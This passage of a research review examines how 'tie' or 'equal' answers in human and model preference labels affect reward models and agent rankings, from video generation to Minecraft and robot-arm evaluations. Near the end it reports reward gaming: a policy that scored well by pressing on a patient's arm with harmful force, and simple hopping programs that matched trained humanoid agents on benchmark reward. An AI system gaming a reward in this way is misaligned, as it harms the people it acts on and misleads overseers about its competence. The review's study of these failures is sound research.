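Ordinary DPO often assigned a larger gap to a tied pair than to a typical clear one. Both tie-aware versions kept the gaps for most ties near zero and well apart from those for clear preferences. They also sorted about 73% of pairs correctly into ties and clear preferences, compared with 60% to 65% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs.

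Chen and colleagues did not test training on ties with a target of 0.5, which is the comparison that matters most for robot labels. Their ordinary DPO had to treat one of the tied texts as better, so its poor results are evidence against forcing a winner but not against the usual 0.5 target.

### Human ties on generated video

For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced 108,000 videos with 12 video generators and hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs. For each pair, the annotators answered "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text prompt. The researchers trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss. They fixed the Rao-Kupper parameter θ at 5, which gives two equally good videos a two-thirds probability of a tie.

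They tested both on a new set of human comparisons. When ties counted as a third answer, they let each model call a tie if its two scores were close, and chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy. A scorer that knows nothing can then do fairly well by calling everything a tie, so the accuracy of random scores matters for reading the results:

| Quality judged | Random scores, ties included | Bradley-Terry, ties included | Rao-Kupper, ties included | Bradley-Terry, ties excluded | Rao-Kupper, ties excluded |
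|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.4% | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59.1% | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with prompt | 37.3% | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Overall | 41.9% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

On motion, the Bradley-Terry model predicted 73.5% of strict preferences correctly but barely beat random scores once ties were counted. It gave many tied pairs a sizeable score gap, so no cut-off separated them from strict preferences. With ties counted, the Rao-Kupper model scored 5 points higher than Bradley-Terry on motion and 8 points higher on visual quality, where ties were apparently most common, but almost no higher on the other qualities. On strict preferences alone, the two models were within about a point of each other on every quality.

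Tie-aware training therefore taught the model to recognise ties but did not make it better at picking winners. The formula may not be the reason for even that gain. The Bradley-Terry loss that Liu and colleagues describe applies only to pairs with a winner, so the Rao-Kupper model probably also learned from many more labels. A third model, trained on the ties with a target of 0.5, would have helped show whether the formula or the extra labels made the difference.

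It is also unclear whether a reward model that recognizes ties better leads to a better generator. Liu and colleagues trained their video generator on pairs ranked by the tie-aware reward model, with a winner in every pair, but did not train one on the Bradley-Terry model's rankings for comparison. Other papers have still adopted the loss, including *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for faster video generation.

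No published work appears to test either model on people's comparisons of agent behaviour. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) is close in subject and collects "A", "B" or "tie" labels for pairs of robot videos. But the labels come from an AI model, and the project tries to keep ties rare instead of modelling them. Its instructions allow a tie only when both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion".

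Researchers could run a proper test on the human labels that Kim and colleagues published. They could train reward models in four ways (dropping the ties, giving ties a target of 0.5, using the Rao-Kupper model and using the Davidson model) and compare the predictions on held-out pairs before training any agents. The agents' scores might not differ much, given how little they changed when *Similarity as Reward Alignment* removed the equal labels.

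### One tie parameter for every pair

In the example with 100 answers, each model could fit its tie parameter to that one pair. A reward model normally shares this parameter across all pairs or fixes it in advance. Fixing ν at 2 lowers Davidson's estimate from 0.51 to 0.40, and fixing θ at 5 raises Rao-Kupper's from 0.32 to 0.37.

A shared value does more harm if some kinds of pairs tie more readily than others. Suppose that 100 people compare two failed attempts at a task, and 12 prefer A, 80 answer equal and 8 prefer B. For two competent attempts, 42 prefer A, 30 answer equal and 28 prefer B. The strict answers favour A by three to two for both pairs, so Davidson's model with a separate ν for each pair gives the same gap of 0.41. With a shared ν of 2, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.16 for the failed attempts and 0.56 for the competent ones, more than three times as large.

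In chess, strong players draw more often than weak ones. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, extended Davidson's model so that the chance of a draw can depend on the two players' average strength. On 24,888 games from the US Open between 2006 and 2019, the extended model fitted much better than one with a constant tie parameter. The deviance information criterion fell from 44,553 to 43,821, and a difference of 2 or 3 already counts as support.

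The size of the effect is less certain. Glickman reports that evenly matched players draw 23.8% of their games if they are average and 48.9% if they are strong. The second figure does not follow from the model, because the calculation leaves the players' strength out of the terms for a win and a loss. The published formula and estimates give about 28%, so draws still become more common with strength, but by much less than reported.

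The model also includes the advantage of playing white, which likewise grows slightly with strength. When annotators compare clips, the equivalent is a habit of favouring the video on one side of the screen, which a similar term could account for.

In agent behaviour, the tie rate may change with average quality differently than it does in chess. Two fallen robots often tie, and two nearly perfect runs may too, while two runs of middling quality differ more. A model in which the tie rate only rises or only falls with average quality can't fit this pattern.

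Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which each use a single tie parameter, to votes from Chatbot Arena and found errors of more than 10% on ties. They then gave each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, which combines a term for each chatbot, and cut the error about a hundredfold.

That works for chatbots because the same ones are compared with each other thousands of times. Most clips appear only once, so a reward model would have to predict the tendency to tie from the video, or estimate one threshold per annotator, which would suit workers like those in *AlignDiff* who seemed to differ mainly in how readily they answered "equal". But if ν in Davidson's model can take any value for each pair, it can account for any number of ties without changing the rewards, and the equal labels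 then affect the estimated gap no more than if the researcher had discarded them.

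## Judging whole episodes in Minecraft and robot evaluations

People also compare videos to rank finished agents. For this, they watch complete attempts at a task instead of clips of a few seconds, and each agent appears in many comparisons. Ties are still common. In the MineRL BASALT contests, where research teams submitted agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft, judges answered "draw" in 80% of comparisons in 2021 and 37% in 2022.

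*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first BASALT contest. The tasks were to find a cave, to build and photograph a waterfall, to pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and to build a new house in the village's style. A judge watched videos of two agents that had started from the same place in the same world, and decided which had done the task better. Eight people made thousands of these comparisons.

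*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid answers for the second contest, from 65 crowd workers who had passed a test of Minecraft knowledge. The workers chose the left player, the right player or "draw", and had to justify their choice in writing. The organisers removed another 417 answers for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant justifications.

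| Task (2022) | Comparisons | Draws | Time limit for the agent | Judge's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% | 3 min | 5.0 min |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% | 5 min | 4.9 min |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% | 5 min | 5.3 min |
| House | 731 | 44% | 12 min | 6.3 min |

*BEDD*, the dataset of the contest's answers, gives the judging times. On the house task, judges watched two videos and answered nine questions in about half the time an agent was allowed for one attempt. Unless most agents stopped early, many judges must have skipped parts of the videos or sped them up, so they may have called some draws because they missed the differences.

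It is unclear why draws fell sharply after 2021. The agents had improved, crowd workers had replaced the contractors, and the new judges had to explain their answers. The 2022 organisers chose pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. Such pairs are often closely matched, so random pairs might have produced even fewer draws.

Neither retrospective reports how often two judges agreed. Any such figure would need correcting for chance, because two judges answering at random would agree 66% of the time with the 2021 share of draws and 34% with the 2022 share. Researchers may still be able to measure agreement in the 2022 data, because some of the 682 to 914 answers per task probably concern the same pair of videos. With 17 agents and about ten worlds, each task has roughly 1,360 possible pairs.

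### Failures, successes and partial progress

If judges are asked which agent completed the task, most of what happens in a video may not matter. Two agents that wander around for three minutes without finding a cave have both failed, even if they took entirely different routes. So a longer video may not reduce ties, even though it gives judges more to compare.

Judges can still prefer one failure to another. One judge quoted in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) favoured a player that hadn't finished the waterfall task because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate". Another judge could reasonably have called that pair a draw.

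Partial progress is harder to judge. Suppose one agent builds a good pen but catches no animals, while another leads two pigs to the right place but builds no pen. The judge has no instructions on which part of the task is worth more. An answer of "draw" may mean that both agents failed, that their achievements are worth the same, or that the two can't be compared.

Separate questions can help distinguish these meanings. On the waterfall task, the form asked whether each player had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with a view of it. It then asked who had moved more efficiently, chosen the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human. Judges were to answer "draw" on location if neither player had made a waterfall, although the form also offered "N/A". A draw on location could therefore mean two equally good waterfalls or none, but the answers to the first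 question show which.

The extra questions also show differences that are lost in a single verdict. The winning team's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but did much worse on location and picture quality.

There is no good evidence that questions about concrete achievements reduce draws in the overall verdict. The animal task had the most such questions and also the highest share of draws, though it was one of the harder tasks. A fair test would show the same videos to two groups of judges and give only one group the questions.

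### RoboArena: a preference and a progress score

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) compared seven policies, the trained programs that control a robot, on real robot arms at seven universities. An evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task such as closing a drawer, and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred by their own criteria, and explained why.

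The paper's main text describes the preference as binary, but an appendix lists "tie" as a possible outcome and includes it in the ranking formula. An automatically generated summary of the results also mentions ties, so evaluators could apparently choose a tie. The paper does not report how often they did so.

| | BASALT 2021 | BASALT 2022 | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which agent did the task better? | Which player is better overall? | Which policy do you prefer? |
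| Judges | 8 | 65 | About 22 |
| Comparisons | Thousands | 3,049 | 612 |
| Share of ties | 80% | 37% | Not reported |
| Agreement between judges | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In *RoboArena*, only the person who ran the robot judged each comparison. Since the project records every attempt, other people could judge the same pairs from video, though they might miss things the original judge saw in the room.

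Progress scores should produce fewer ties than a record of only success or failure. If two policies each succeed 10% of the time, independently, they tie on 82% of attempts, nearly always because both fail. A progress score can separate some of those failures. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) treats a high tie rate as a sign that a metric is too coarse for a fine ranking.

Evaluators often preferred one policy even when they had given both the same progress score. In one comparison, both policies closed the drawer most of the way, but one went straight to it while the other was distracted by plastic food. In another, both took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that put it down in a more natural place. Preferences and scores disagreed in 11% of the 612 comparisons (about 67). That figure also includes cases in which the evaluator preferred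 the policy with the lower score, so it doesn't show how often evaluators preferred one of two policies with equal scores.

These preferences add information about style, but they also depend more on the individual evaluator. If two policies both close a drawer, someone who cares only about the result would call it a tie, while someone who values speed would prefer the faster one. Reporting both progress and preference shows readers whether a policy won by doing more of the task or by doing the same thing more smoothly.

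### How ties change a ranking

A program turns the comparisons into a ranking by estimating one strength for each agent. Both BASALT contests used TrueSkill, a rating system developed for video games. Like the Rao-Kupper model, it treats a draw as a difference smaller than a set margin, but it assumes normally distributed noise. A draw brings the two ratings closer together.

Milani and colleagues call draws uninformative, and they collected extra answers on the animal and house tasks because those tasks had so many draws. However, draws do help show how close two agents are, even though they don't show which should rank higher.

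The organisers standardised the ratings on each task before averaging them. This normally means dividing by the standard deviation, which can distort the final result by magnifying small random differences when every agent performs alike. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1. In 2021, scores on the house task ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18, compared with −0.76 to 2.81 on the waterfall task, so the house task had very little influence on who won.

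Robot evaluations treat ties in several ways. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which tests policies in simulated copies of real scenes, records ties but leaves them out when it fits the Bradley-Terry model. *AnyRank* (2026) uses Davidson's model to rank 15 policies from *RoboArena*. Elo ratings, one of the simpler methods that Atreya and colleagues tested, count a tie as half a win.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose evaluators compare policies A and B with the same baseline 100 times each:

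| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Lead over baseline, ties dropped | Lead over baseline, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 88 | 2 | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| Policy B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

A ranks first if the researchers drop the ties, and B ranks first if each tie counts as half a win. Davidson's model also ranks B first if both pairs share one tie parameter, but ranks A first if each pair has its own. If A and B attempted the same tasks, the ties are a reason to rank B higher, because A rarely did better than the baseline. But if A happened to get tasks that neither policy could do, its ties are weak evidence of its strength. This could easily happen in *RoboArena*, where evaluators choose the tasks.

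Atreya and colleagues therefore developed a ranking method that groups comparisons by difficulty, which it infers from the answers. It assumes that each policy either solves a task or fails, independently of the other, and that a policy wins if it alone succeeds. If both succeed 90% of the time, each wins 9% of comparisons, and the other 82% end in two successes or two failures. The published formula gives a tie a probability of less than 18% in this case, so the probabilities of the three outcomes do not add up to 100%. The formula also does not account for evaluators preferring one success to another, which they often did.

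Even so, this method matched the reference ranking better than Elo or the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Evaluators built that reference by running all seven policies on every task, 4,284 attempts in total, and averaging their progress scores. Since the reference uses progress alone, it cannot show whether preferences about style improve a ranking.

A ranking may also depend on where the comparisons took place. *RoboColosseum* (2026) divided its evaluation sites into independent groups and checked whether the groups ranked the policies in the same order. For the SO-101 robot arm, agreement was only 59%, with a rank correlation of 0.30. These figures measure agreement between rankings, not how often two people gave the same answer about the same pair.

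### Marking progress within one episode

Another approach avoids comparing two episodes. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) worked with five-minute episodes in a simulated playhouse, where a person gave an agent instructions or asked it questions. Two episodes could involve different rooms, conversations and tasks. Even if they began the same way, they could soon diverge too far to compare.

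Raters instead watched one episode and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. For example, when a person asked for a roll of tissue in the bathtub, raters marked picking it up as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. They made about 14 marks per episode, and more than 5 million in total.

The researchers then trained the reward model on pairs of moments from the same episode. If the only marks between two moments were positive, the model learned to score the later moment higher. If they were all negative, it learned to score the earlier one higher. The researchers ignored pairs with both kinds of mark between them. An agent that dropped the tissue and picked it up again might be no better or worse off than before, but this method would not record a tie.

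An unmarked moment was not a tie either. A rater may leave a moment unmarked because nothing important happened or because they overlooked something. The researchers also tried a model that predicted "positive", "negative" or "no mark" at each step, but it did worse in early tests.

Agents trained with these marks succeeded more than 90% as often as people did in similar interactions, and did better than agents that had only imitated people. The study did not train an agent on comparisons of whole episodes, so it does not show which kind of feedback works better.

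The paper shows one episode that six people marked, but episodes had only 1.2 raters on average, and the main text gives no figure for agreement between raters. Measuring agreement would require a rule for how close in time two marks must be to count as the same judgement, since two raters might both notice that the agent dropped the tissue but click a second apart.

### When people and the benchmark disagree

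People can also rate one video at a time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compared such ratings with benchmark scores for the same behaviour. Two of its authors rated 257 clips on a five-point scale for how fully the agent completed its task. The paper gives the number of tasks as 21 in some places and 22 in others. The last column shows the rank correlation between ratings and scores, which is 1 if they put the clips in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

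| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: simple tasks with a robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo: mostly simple moving robots | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: a robot arm that helps a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

(Scores and ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.)

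The correlation was highest for simple manipulation tasks, where a viewer can usually see whether the arm has opened a drawer or pressed a button. It was lower for the moving robots in MuJoCo, where speed is hard to judge by eye. In Assistax, raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the person. One policy that scored well pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

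On HumanoidBench, the correlation was low partly because the benchmark rewarded robots for moving forwards while upright, even when the raters did not consider the movement walking. The researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place and scored about as well as the trained agents.

Only 24 clips have completion ratings from both raters. The raters gave exactly the same rating 42% of the time, but most of their disagreements were small. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. When a rater unknowingly saw the same clip again, their two ratings matched 84% of the time.

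They agreed less about whether the behaviour looked natural, with a correlation of 0.54 on 17 clips. But on HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. If researchers turned those ratings into comparisons, at least 92% of the pairs would be ties. A person who watched two clips side by side might still prefer one, so a tie between separate ratings is not the same as an "equal" answer to a direct comparison.

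### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can judge far more videos than people can. Some are allowed to answer that neither video is better. *TrustRoboReward* allows this but keeps ties rare, because they would give its method for correcting reward scores less information. To reduce any bias towards one position, it instructs the model to describe video B before video A and combines the model's answers from both orders of the videos.

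In the clip-rating study, the model Claude Opus 5 rated completion one video at a time and did not compare videos. On clips with low benchmark scores, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as people's. On high-scoring clips, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model was thus least accurate on good behaviour, where close comparisons become more common as agents improve.

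It also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the important part of the task. The human raters noticed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. The raters could flag a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. A model needs a similar option, and information the video doesn't show, such as speed or contact force.

The study compares the model and people separately with the benchmark, so it doesn't show how often the model would agree with a person about a pair of videos. Researchers could measure this by giving the model and at least two people the same pairs and the same possible answers. They would also need to report how often each answered "equal". If people call 37% of pairs a draw, as in the 2022 BASALT contest, a model that always picks a winner can agree with them on at most 63%.
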